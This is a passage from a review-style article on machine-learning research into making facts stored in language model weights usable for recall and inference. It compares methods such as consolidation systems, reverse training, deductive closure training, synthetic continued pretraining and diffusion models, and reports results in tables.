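The most informative result on making facts usable comes from a control experiment. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences, so the models might have practised the kind of inference in the test. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained models on 24 prompts that only asked them to recall or restate the fact. Models trained on one repeated sentence had often stated the fact without answering the question, with a gap of 27.4 percentage points between lenient and strict scores. The new prompts cut the gap to 5.4 points. Varied wording alone made the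 facts more usable, at least for questions that name Zorvathine. A question that described the metal and asked for its name would be a harder test.

Putting the facts back in the prompt still worked better than relying on the weights. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with another, models trained on varied examples scored about 46 percent without the fact in the prompt and 77 percent with it.

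### Learning while reading

A model could also update its weights as it reads, with no separate training phase. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested the simplest version of this. The model could see only the last 2,048 tokens of a document. After predicting each chunk, it took one gradient step on that chunk, which changed part of its upper layers. The weights went back to their original values before the next document.

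This helped models with ordinary attention to predict what came next. Their loss over a book fell by 5 to 8 percent, and one of them did better with its 2,048-token window and updates than with the previous 32,000 tokens in view and no updates. If the updates had also stored what the book said, the model should have been able to answer questions about passages that had left the window. Saka compared three conditions on the same questions, and these are some of the results:

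| Model and test | Whole document in view (%) | Last 2,048 tokens only (%) | Last 2,048 tokens, weights updated on the whole document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, finding planted items in 4,000 tokens | 84 | 32 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, finding planted items in 16,000 tokens | 81 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, finding planted items in 4,000 tokens | 87 | 40 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, classifying US Supreme Court opinions | 65 | 40 | 40 |

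The updated weights recovered essentially none of the lost accuracy in these tests or the others. Saka attributes this to the updates capturing the document's vocabulary and style, which help with prediction, without linking particular facts to the cues that would retrieve them.

The larger model is a weaker test than it looks because most of its layers use a mechanism other than ordinary attention, and the updates had barely improved its predictions. The smaller model's result is more informative because its predictions did improve. Each test had only about 100 questions, so a recovery of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

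The study's design also made the weight updates unlikely to help. Each chunk got one gradient step, whereas invented facts needed hundreds of exposures in the experiments by Gaber and colleagues. None of the models had been trained to use weights that change as they read. Saka notes that other researchers have trained models to do this and report that they retrieve more. The study is therefore evidence against adding such updates to an existing model, but it doesn't show what a model designed for them could do.

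Saka also tried writing particular facts into the weights with many more steps. Twenty passes over each fact let Qwen3-4B repeat the facts perfectly and answer half of the reworded questions. After it was trained on thirty facts this way, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5 to 48.5 percent. Much of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the score still fell from 86 to 72 percent under more lenient marking.

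The sharpest contrast came from a task with a hidden rule about three whole numbers, such as each being larger than the last. A model trained on the text of the rule could recite it perfectly but was no better than chance at labelling new triples. Saka then had the model label triples with the rule in its prompt, and trained it to give the same labels without the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 after this training, almost the same as the 0.84 it scored with the rule in its prompt.

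Training a model to reproduce another model's outputs is called distillation, and here the model was trained to reproduce its own. It learned to use the rule because it practised using it. But both the practice and the test involved sorting triples, so the new triples were fresh samples of a familiar task. To choose that practice, Saka had to know in advance what the rule would be used for.

### Turning text into weights

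Several systems from 2026 build on the same idea, in which a model that can see some text teaches a version of itself that cannot see it.

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) has a model read a text and write questions that might come up later. The model answers them with the text in view, then learns to give the same answers without it. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResMem, which does something similar with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, but trains a separate memory network to adjust the original model's predictions.

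*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) presents CLAM, a system that avoids training at the time of use. A second network, trained beforehand on a large set of artificial conversations, reads a user's past sessions and directly outputs a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. CLAM also keeps the original text and searches it for each question.

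Google's version has two phases modelled on sleep. *The sleep framework* (Google Research, October 2026) announced it, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The method builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which proposed viewing a model as a set of nested learning problems. The model's fast blocks of weights change often, and its slower blocks change rarely. Just before a fast block changes, the system adds a few new weights to the next slower block and trains only those, on text the model generates itself, until the changed model behaves like the old one.

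In the second phase, "dreaming", the model writes several pieces of text about new material, and the system trains a separate copy of the model on each. The system rewards the model for the pieces that made copies do better on a test task, so the model gradually learns to write text that is useful for training.

| System | What goes into the weights | When | What the tests ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
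| Sleep framework | What faster-changing weights held, then the model's notes on new material | At set intervals, while no new input arrives | Mostly recall and retention, plus a few new puzzles |
| Cortex | The model's answers to questions it expects about a text | When a text arrives | Recall, simple inferences, and use of new software |
| ResMem | The effect of reading retrieved Wikipedia passages | Once, before use | Mostly recall, with one set of questions that join two facts |
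| CLAM | A fixed-size summary of one user's sessions | As sessions accumulate | Recall of conversations, with some questions that combine sessions |

### Recall and inference in the new systems

Cortex, by Zhang and colleagues, has the clearest separate measurements of recall and inference. They wrote fifty changed facts, one after another, into a model with 14 billion weights. They tried two designs, one that adds new units to the network and one that makes small changes to the existing weights. After all fifty, both designs answered about 95 percent of direct questions correctly. On questions that required a further inference from the changed fact, the design with new units scored 49.4 percent and the design that changes existing weights scored 30.7 percent.

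Forgetting explains little of that gap, because the inference scores were only slightly higher right after the model learned each fact, at 52.4 and 36.1 percent. The weights stored the facts in a form that worked well for recall but much less well for inference. The model may also fail some of these inferences with the fact in its prompt, so storage may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues report that the better design recovered 88.9 percent of the benefit of having the facts in the prompt. That figure averages direct questions, rewordings and inferences, so it is a poor measure of inference alone.

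Their results with software are more encouraging. They gave models the documentation for 15 recent Python packages, then removed it and set programming and debugging tasks. When a model had learned all the packages together, Cortex recovered between 45 and 80 percent of the benefit of having the documentation in view, depending on the model. Writing a working program takes more than repeating the documentation, but the documentation makes it fairly obvious what people will want to do with a package, so the practice questions were likely to be close to the test tasks.

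Cortex also tests replay directly. The system keeps its old practice questions but throws away the texts they came from. Before each new fact, the current model answers the old questions again, and training mixes those answers with the new material. After the system learned 25 more facts, its accuracy on the first 25, counting direct and reworded questions, stayed above 96 percent. Without the old questions, accuracy fell to 40.5 percent in the design with new units and 8.0 percent in the other design. It fell even though the system had frozen all the weights it had used for earlier facts, because later additions still changed the output of the whole network.

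In the sleep framework, most of the gain in learning new material came from dreaming. Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage after the passage was gone:

| Method | After one passage (%) | After 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training text | 46.7 | 43.2 |
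| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9 | 46.2 |

These questions come from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, so they mainly test storage. Dreaming resembles the augmentation that Lampinen and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments, but here the model learns from results what kind of text to write. Dreaming also mixes in randomly chosen parts of the network to look for connections between unrelated knowledge. Removing this mixing lowered scores by only 0.9 and 1.5 points, but such connections would rarely help answer a SQuAD question.

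The best evidence that the framework achieves more than recall is its 80 percent success rate on visual puzzles, compared with 72.5 percent for SEAL. The test used only eight puzzles, drawn from a set that excluded tasks the model could not normally solve. The framework did better at keeping old knowledge. A model that learned to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other, with three levels of consolidation, scored nearly as well as when it learned each language alone.

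ResMem only slightly raised a score for overlap with the right answer, from 32.8 to 34.5 percent across five sets of questions. The rise was largest on the two-fact questions of HotpotQA, from 23.5 to 26.3 percent, which was almost the same result as giving the model retrieved passages along with the question. With one setting for all 38,627 questions, ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers but made 381 right ones wrong.

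### Weights and a store together

CLAM can run with the adapter alone, the text store alone, or both, so comparing its results across these setups bears directly on the theory of complementary learning systems. Suri and Manocha tested it with three open models on LoCoMo's questions about conversations. Accuracy was 22 to 24 percent with the adapter alone, 41 to 48 percent with the store alone, and 48 to 55 percent with both.

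The adapter helped most on the 36 percent of questions where the store did not return the evidence, adding 12 to 15 points. With oracle retrieval, it still added about 5 points for two of the three models, but nothing for the third. Suri and Manocha conclude that the weights hold knowledge that is drawn from many sessions and not contained in any single passage.

Some of the extra points could come from the adapter making the model better at this kind of question, whatever the user had said. Suri and Manocha trained the network that makes the adapters on questions similar to those in the test, and part of each adapter is the same for every user. They showed that an adapter with random weights is useless, but this does not rule out a general improvement. An adapter made from a different user's conversations would be a better comparison. On a second benchmark, adding the adapter to the store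 raised the score by between 1.7 and 6.4 points on 173 questions, which is too little to tell clearly from chance.

Even if all of the gain is real, the text store accounted for most of the system's performance. Suri and Manocha kept the store because, as they acknowledge, a fixed-size adapter cannot hold every name and date in a growing history.

### Rehearsing goals that nobody pursued

All of these systems depend on practising the right things. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Wilka Carvalho and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for choosing what to practise, called Multitask Preplay. An agent replays a real experience and, from some point in it, simulates pursuing a different goal that was within reach at the time. It then learns from both the simulation and the real experience.

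The agent walked past a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid. Ordinary replay would train it again on the route to the pyramid. With preplay, it would return in simulation to the moment when the sphere was nearby and practise going to the sphere instead. If it later had to reach the sphere, it would already have a route in its weights and would not need to retrieve the memory of the walk.

Carvalho and colleagues first tested Multitask Preplay as a theory of human behaviour. People learned to reach some goals in a small grid world, then had to reach others that had been accessible earlier but that they had not pursued. The theory predicted their behaviour better than standard accounts in which people plan a route when they need it or learn general predictions about where their actions lead. This held even when people did not know the other goals would matter. The theory also predicted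 behaviour in Craftax, a larger two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, where players see only part of the world at a time.

This is much closer to the rats in the Y-shaped maze than a test of recall is. It also challenges the idea that people generalise by retrieving an episode when a question comes up, since here they seem to have done some of the generalising beforehand. But a good match to behaviour doesn't show that the rehearsal took place, because a person might behave similarly by quickly recalling the earlier walk.

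Artificial agents trained with preplay also did better in new Craftax worlds, provided that the same kinds of goal tended to occur together there as in training. That condition matters because an agent has to guess which goals are worth rehearsing. If a goal has a probability $p$ of coming up, and preparation would then save an amount of effort $s$, rehearsing it at a cost $c$ pays only when

$$p\,s > c$$

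An agent that passes twenty objects in a maze can perhaps rehearse all of them. With facts, there is much more to rehearse because they can be combined. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, and even more combinations of three, but people will ask about almost none of the pairs. The agent also needs a model of its surroundings that is good enough to simulate what it never did. Otherwise, it will practise routes that don't exist.

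Retrieval delays this work until there is a question, and then depends on the search finding the relevant episodes. Rehearsal makes likely questions quick to answer, but an agent that deletes its episodes afterwards can't consult them when an unlikely question comes up.

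## Remedies that do not store episodes

Preplay and the other consolidation methods start from stored experiences, but several remedies store none. Researchers have changed the text a model trains on, taught models to reason before they answer, and replaced next-word prediction with objectives that predict text in more than one direction. They tested many of these remedies on the same reversals and inferences used to test memory methods, so the results can be compared, although the models were rarely the same.

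### Text in both orders

A network trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" is not trained to predict "Plato" from "Aristotle". In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a backwards copy of every training text. The model still processes text from left to right, but the later words come first in the copy, so it is trained to predict "Plato" after "Aristotle". It can distinguish the copies from ordinary text by their odd syntax, much as it can distinguish two languages.

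The main complication is that reversing text word by word also reverses names, turning "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which the model then has to put back in order. In a test with invented names, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8 percent accuracy on reversals missing from the training data when names had two words, and 2.0 percent when they had five. Keeping each name intact gave 100 percent at every length. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order worked equally well, provided the chunks could be at least as long as a name.

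Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on statements about the fictional celebrities. When the statements put the name first, the model never produced the name from the description after ordinary training, but did so 99.0 percent of the time after training with random chunks. When the statements put the description first, it produced the description from the name 4.0 percent of the time after ordinary training and 70.0 percent of the time with random chunks.

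The gain was much smaller for facts about real people learned from ordinary text. One model with 1.4 billion weights was trained on a trillion tokens in both normal and reverse order, and another of the same size was trained on two trillion tokens in normal order only. Given a parent's name and ten attempts to name their celebrity child, the first model succeeded 10.4 percent of the time and the second 3.9 percent. The reverse-trained model averaged 47.6 on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for the other, which had seen twice as much distinct text.

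Reverse training can also fail on questions very similar to those it was designed for. On invented biographies, models trained this way could name a person from all six details up to 99.8 percent of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. A reversed biography puts the name after all the details, so training never requires the model to produce the name from just one of them.

Training on reversed text can also lead a model to make false inferences, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply "Bob likes Alice". Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) tested this with one-way relations in *The Factorization Curse*. A model trained on reversed statements with the names kept intact wrongly inferred the reverse relation 44 percent of the time. Putting markers around the reversed text removed these errors.

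### Training on what follows from a fact

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds a fact's implications to the training data. A language model writes statements that follow from a given statement and others that contradict it, then estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method picks the most probable combination of true and false labels that is logically consistent, and trains the model on the statements labelled true.

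Suppose the model gives the original statement a probability of 0.6, an implication of it 0.2 and a contradiction 0.9. If the original is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives $0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.012$. If the original is false, the most probable combination is a false implication and a true contradiction, which gives $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.288$. The method therefore rejects a statement that the model would have accepted if asked about it alone. When the original comes from a trusted source, the method fixes it as true and discards whatever conflicts with it.

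Training Llama 2 7B only on statements it had written itself, including implications and contradictions of its initial statements, raised its accuracy at judging claims from 71.7 to 83.5 percent. Training on the initial statements alone raised accuracy to 80.0 percent, and the difference between 80.0 and 83.5 percent was not statistically significant.

The implications mattered more when the model had to learn new facts. Akyürek and colleagues gave it changed facts, such as a new prime minister, and asked questions that joined them to other facts, such as whom the prime minister is married to. They also tested MeLLo, which keeps the changed facts in an external store:

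| Method | Correct with 20 changed facts (%) | Correct with 1,000 changed facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| MeLLo, an external store | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| Deductive closure training | 35.6 | 15.4 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between augmentation and a store, and augmentation did better. However, MeLLo relies on the model to break a question into steps, which may have been too hard for a small model from 2023. The augmented training data was also in the same question-and-answer format as the test. Every method did worse with 1,000 changes than with 20.

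Results on reversals were uneven. After training on facts such as the name of Jennifer Lawrence's mother, accuracy on the reversed question rose from 2.2 to 48.3 percent, while accuracy in the trained direction fell from 95.3 to 87.9 percent. For names paired with descriptions, reversed accuracy reached only 10.7 or 15.7 percent, depending on the order in training. Akyürek and colleagues deliberately asked for implications in general, while Lampinen and colleagues, whose augmentation nearly matched prompting, asked specifically for reversals.

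### Rewriting a small library

A company might want a model to learn a few hundred documents that nobody else has written about. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. Their system, EntiGraph, used GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in each text, and then to describe how pairs and triples of them were related in that text. They trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting 455 million tokens.

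They tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options:

| System | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no access to the texts | 39.5 |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text | 56.2 |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4 |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6 |

Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but each further batch improved the model less than the same amount of EntiGraph text did. Writing about relations therefore seems to have a benefit beyond that of rewording.

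Training on the new text gave the model about 80 percent of the gain from retrieval. This is a strong result for augmentation, because retrieval found the right article for 99.6 percent of the questions. Part of the gain from training may be due to GPT-4, though, which wrote the text and is a much stronger model than Llama, which was trained on it. When GPT-4 was given the right article, it answered 86.1 percent of the questions correctly, so Llama's errors with retrieval came mostly from how it used the text, not from the search.

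The method takes a lot of computation, since the EntiGraph text was about 350 times as long as the originals. Yang and colleagues explain the diminishing returns with a simple model in which training memorises direct links between entities. Each round picks an ordered pair of entities at random. If a chain of known links leads from the first to the second, the round adds direct links from the first to every other entity on the chain.

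With $V$ entities there are $V(V-1)$ ordered pairs. The chance that $t$ rounds never pick a particular pair is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{V(V-1)}\right)^t$$

For 100 entities, about half the pairs have still not been picked after 6,900 rounds. Some of these will have gained a link anyway, because they lay along another pair's chain. Pairs with no chain between them never gain a link, so in this model the method can only make explicit what the documents already imply.

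### Teaching a model to search its own knowledge

A model can also recall relevant facts after it receives a question, writing them one at a time into its context window. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this with invented facts.

Chaudhry and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on two sets of facts, adapted from the semantic structure benchmark used by Lampinen and colleagues. Each set had 7,140 documents and 350 categories with nonsense names. The second set had different names and mostly different properties, and they left it out of all later training.

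A separate Gemini model then wrote a few examples of how to reason about the first set. It had the right answers but was told to write as if it were working them out, including some memory errors that it then corrected. It was also told to recall only facts whose subject was the thing it was reasoning about, which fits the way networks store facts. When reasoning about France, it could use "France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower", but it could use "The Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark in France" only after its reasoning had moved to the tower.

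After fine-tuning the model on these examples, Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 974 questions to reward it for correct answers. They compared it with models trained on the plain documents or on augmented ones, which also received reinforcement learning but could not write out any reasoning. They also compared it with a model given the full training set in its prompt. Each model had to list every correct answer to a question and lost marks for wrong or missing answers.

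On syllogisms, reasoning did about as well as having the documents in the prompt. It also clearly beat augmentation on reversals that could be solved indirectly through other facts. Augmentation did better on strict reversals, which can't be solved that way, probably because the added text included the statements in the test.

On the second set of facts, augmentation gave no measurable gain over plain fine-tuning. The model that reasoned did about as well as it had on the first set, and it now beat augmentation on strict reversals. It still did far worse than the model with the documents in its prompt.

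The comparison is somewhat unfair to augmentation because nobody had augmented the second set, though developers can run an automatic rewriting method on new documents as they arrive. The main difference is that augmentation needs extra work for every document, whereas a model that has learned to search its own knowledge needs it for every question. The second set also had the same structure and kinds of question as the first, so the experiment shows that the skill carries over to new facts but doesn't test whether it carries over to new kinds of inference.

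### The free-diver and the Kraken

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested strict reversals with the fictional celebrities. The model learned about some people only from sentences that gave the name before the description, and then had to name them from their descriptions. During the first stage, the researchers had it practise producing random names from the dataset, because a model that has never produced a name cannot guess it.

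One question was which record-breaking free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken. The model starts with Cassidy Hammond, recalls that this person designed a floating city, and rules them out. It also rules out Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards, and Tyler Oakridge, who was the first person on Mars. The model goes through 22 people in this way, some more than once, before it reaches Dominic Mullins and recalls that he swam with the Kraken. It checks several more people, including a free-diver who reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and then answers "Dominic Mullins".

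Chaudhry and colleagues call this generating and verifying. To look for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model might list famous actors and recall who each one's mother is, which never requires it to reverse a fact.

The checks are unreliable, however. In the same reasoning, the model gives one mystery series to two different authors and the discovery of one lost city to two archaeologists. Suppose it wrongly accepts a false candidate with probability $f$. Its chance of passing $n$ wrong candidates without a mistake is

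$$(1-f)^n$$

If $f$ is 2 percent, that chance is about 64 percent after 22 candidates but under 2 percent after 200. The model must also think of the right name and recognise it. This dataset has 120 names, while a question about a real person could have millions of candidates.

Plain fine-tuning failed on these questions even with 16 attempts. The model that reasoned got some right and improved with more attempts, but having the facts in the prompt still worked much better than either.

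### Objectives that predict in any order

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposed that filling in blanks, with text visible on both sides, might avoid the one-way learning that next-word prediction produces. Kitouni and colleagues put the problem in terms of probability. There are two ways to write the probability of two tokens appearing together:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

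Next-word training fits only the first product, which leaves $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ untrained.

Kitouni and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words, varying the hidden share at random from almost none to almost all. In a small test with invented pairs, these models reached 100 percent accuracy in both directions. Models trained to predict the next word scored 100 percent forwards and zero backwards, and those trained with a fixed hidden share scored 21 percent forwards and 22 percent backwards. One likely reason for the low scores with a fixed share is that a long name may never be completely hidden, so the model can always guess the rest from a visible part.

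On invented biographies, the model trained with a varying share named the person from the birth date alone 68 percent of the time, while reverse training scored about zero on the same task. The comparison isn't exact, because Kitouni and colleagues used 10,000 people and Golovneva and colleagues used 100,000. The backward score kept rising long after the forward score had reached 100 percent, so the gain required much more training.

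### Diffusion language models

Training with a varying hidden share is also the basis of masked diffusion models, which write by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights. Its developers gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next line or the one before:

| Model | Next line (%) | Previous line (%) |
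|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA's scores in the two directions are much closer, but mainly because it is worse at giving the next line. It leads by between 4 and 8 points at giving the previous line. According to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a stronger successor, LLaDA's general performance was still behind that of ordinary models such as Qwen2.5.

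The contrast was sharper when Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models and three ordinary ones on facts about parents and children, stated in one order only. The diffusion models answered 44 to 54 percent of reversed questions correctly, compared with 0.5 to 16 percent for the ordinary models. One of the ordinary models, Qwen3.5 4B, can reason before answering, but its answers were limited to 32 tokens, so the experiment did not test its reasoning.

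Jeon and colleagues also explain why filling in blanks helps. Hiding the first name in "A is B" trains a model to predict A from B, but only when B stands to the right of the gap. In the reversed question B stands to the left. In a one-layer model, the support that B at position $j$ gives to A at a hidden position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention paid to B and $Y_{A,B}$ is the stored association from B to A. Many modern designs let a word's position affect the attention but not the stored association. The reversed question can then use the same $Y_{A,B}$, provided the model still attends to B.

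To test this, they changed only how a one-layer model represents position. On ten-token sequences, reversed accuracy was 11.5 percent when position was mixed into each word's representation, 43.1 percent with the method LLaDA uses, and 99.8 percent with one that simply adjusts attention according to distance. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small models.

The benefit is unreliable in larger models. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA on facts of the form "A's parent is B". The model correctly answered 92.0 percent of questions in that form, but only 46.7 percent of questions asking for B's child. It correctly answered only 24.5 percent of questions of the form "Whose child is A?", which keep the trained direction and change only the wording. For facts about companies and their chief executives, accuracy on reversed questions was 0.4 percent or less.

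The training may be part of the reason. Its last and longest stage gave LLaDA the whole question and hid only the answer, so it trained the model in one direction, as ordinary training does. He et al. tried hiding whole names at once and adding some reversed facts, but the score for B's child rose only from 46.7 to 49.8 percent.

### Practice at combining

Cognitive scientists have suggested another remedy, which concerns combinations rather than facts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and that nothing built into neural networks guaranteed the same ability. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks for this ability with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "walk twice and turn left" that a network translates into sequences of actions.

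Recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, scored over 99 percent when Lake and Baroni tested them on commands held out at random. But when the training data included "jump" only by itself, the networks almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly, although they had been trained on "walk twice" and "run twice". They also did badly on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

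Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), training a small transformer on many practice tasks, each with its own made-up language. In each task, the network received example phrases with their meanings and a new phrase to interpret. If "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "dax fep" three red circles, then "lug fep" should mean three blue circles. Because the meanings changed from task to task, memorising them was useless, and the network had to learn to combine the meanings given in its input.

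On a similar test, the network gave the right output about 82 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for people, and made mistakes similar to theirs. Its error rate on the "jump" test from SCAN was below 1 percent, but it failed completely on the longer sequences.

Lake and Baroni take this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a standard network acquired the ability through practice alone. Tim Woydt and colleagues dispute this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), arguing that such networks succeed, if at all, only within a very narrow kind of set-up. The network's failure on longer sequences supports their view, as does Lake and Baroni's inclusion of humanlike mistakes in the practice tasks, which makes the match with people's errors less surprising. Still, the result refutes the strong claim that a standard network cannot learn to combine familiar parts in new ways.

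Some networks can handle the longer sequences. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that a version of GPT-3 solved that part of SCAN almost perfectly when its prompt showed how to break a command into steps.

This kind of training mostly prepares a network to use memory rather than replacing memory. Because the examples are in the network's input, it learns to use its context better, not to store facts in its weights more flexibly. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks without such practice gained little from retrieval, even when it was perfect.

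### The remedies side by side

The last row shows an external store for comparison.

| Remedy | When the cost comes | Does someone have to guess future tasks? | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | In training, which covers every text twice | Yes, that questions will run backwards | Reversals between names and descriptions | Naming a person from one detail out of six |
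| Deductive closure training | Before and during training | Partly, in choosing which implications to ask for | Questions joining new facts to others; some family reversals | Most reversals between names and descriptions |
| Synthetic continued pretraining | Before and during training, with about 350 times as much text | Partly, in choosing which things to relate | Questions about a small library | Still slightly behind retrieval |
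| Trained reasoning | Some in training, then more at every question | The kind of question, but not the facts | Syllogisms and roundabout reversals, including on new facts | Most strict reversals |
| Filling in blanks, including diffusion models | In training, sometimes with many more passes | No, but training has to hide the right words | Reversals in small tests, and about half of family reversals in larger models | Reversals between companies and chief executives |
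| Meta-learning for compositionality | In training, on many practice tasks | Yes, the kind of combination | New combinations of items in context | Longer sequences; facts stored in weights |
| External store with search | At every question, plus upkeep | No, but the search has to suit the question | Reversals and codebooks, when the right item is retrieved | Finding items that share no wording with the question |
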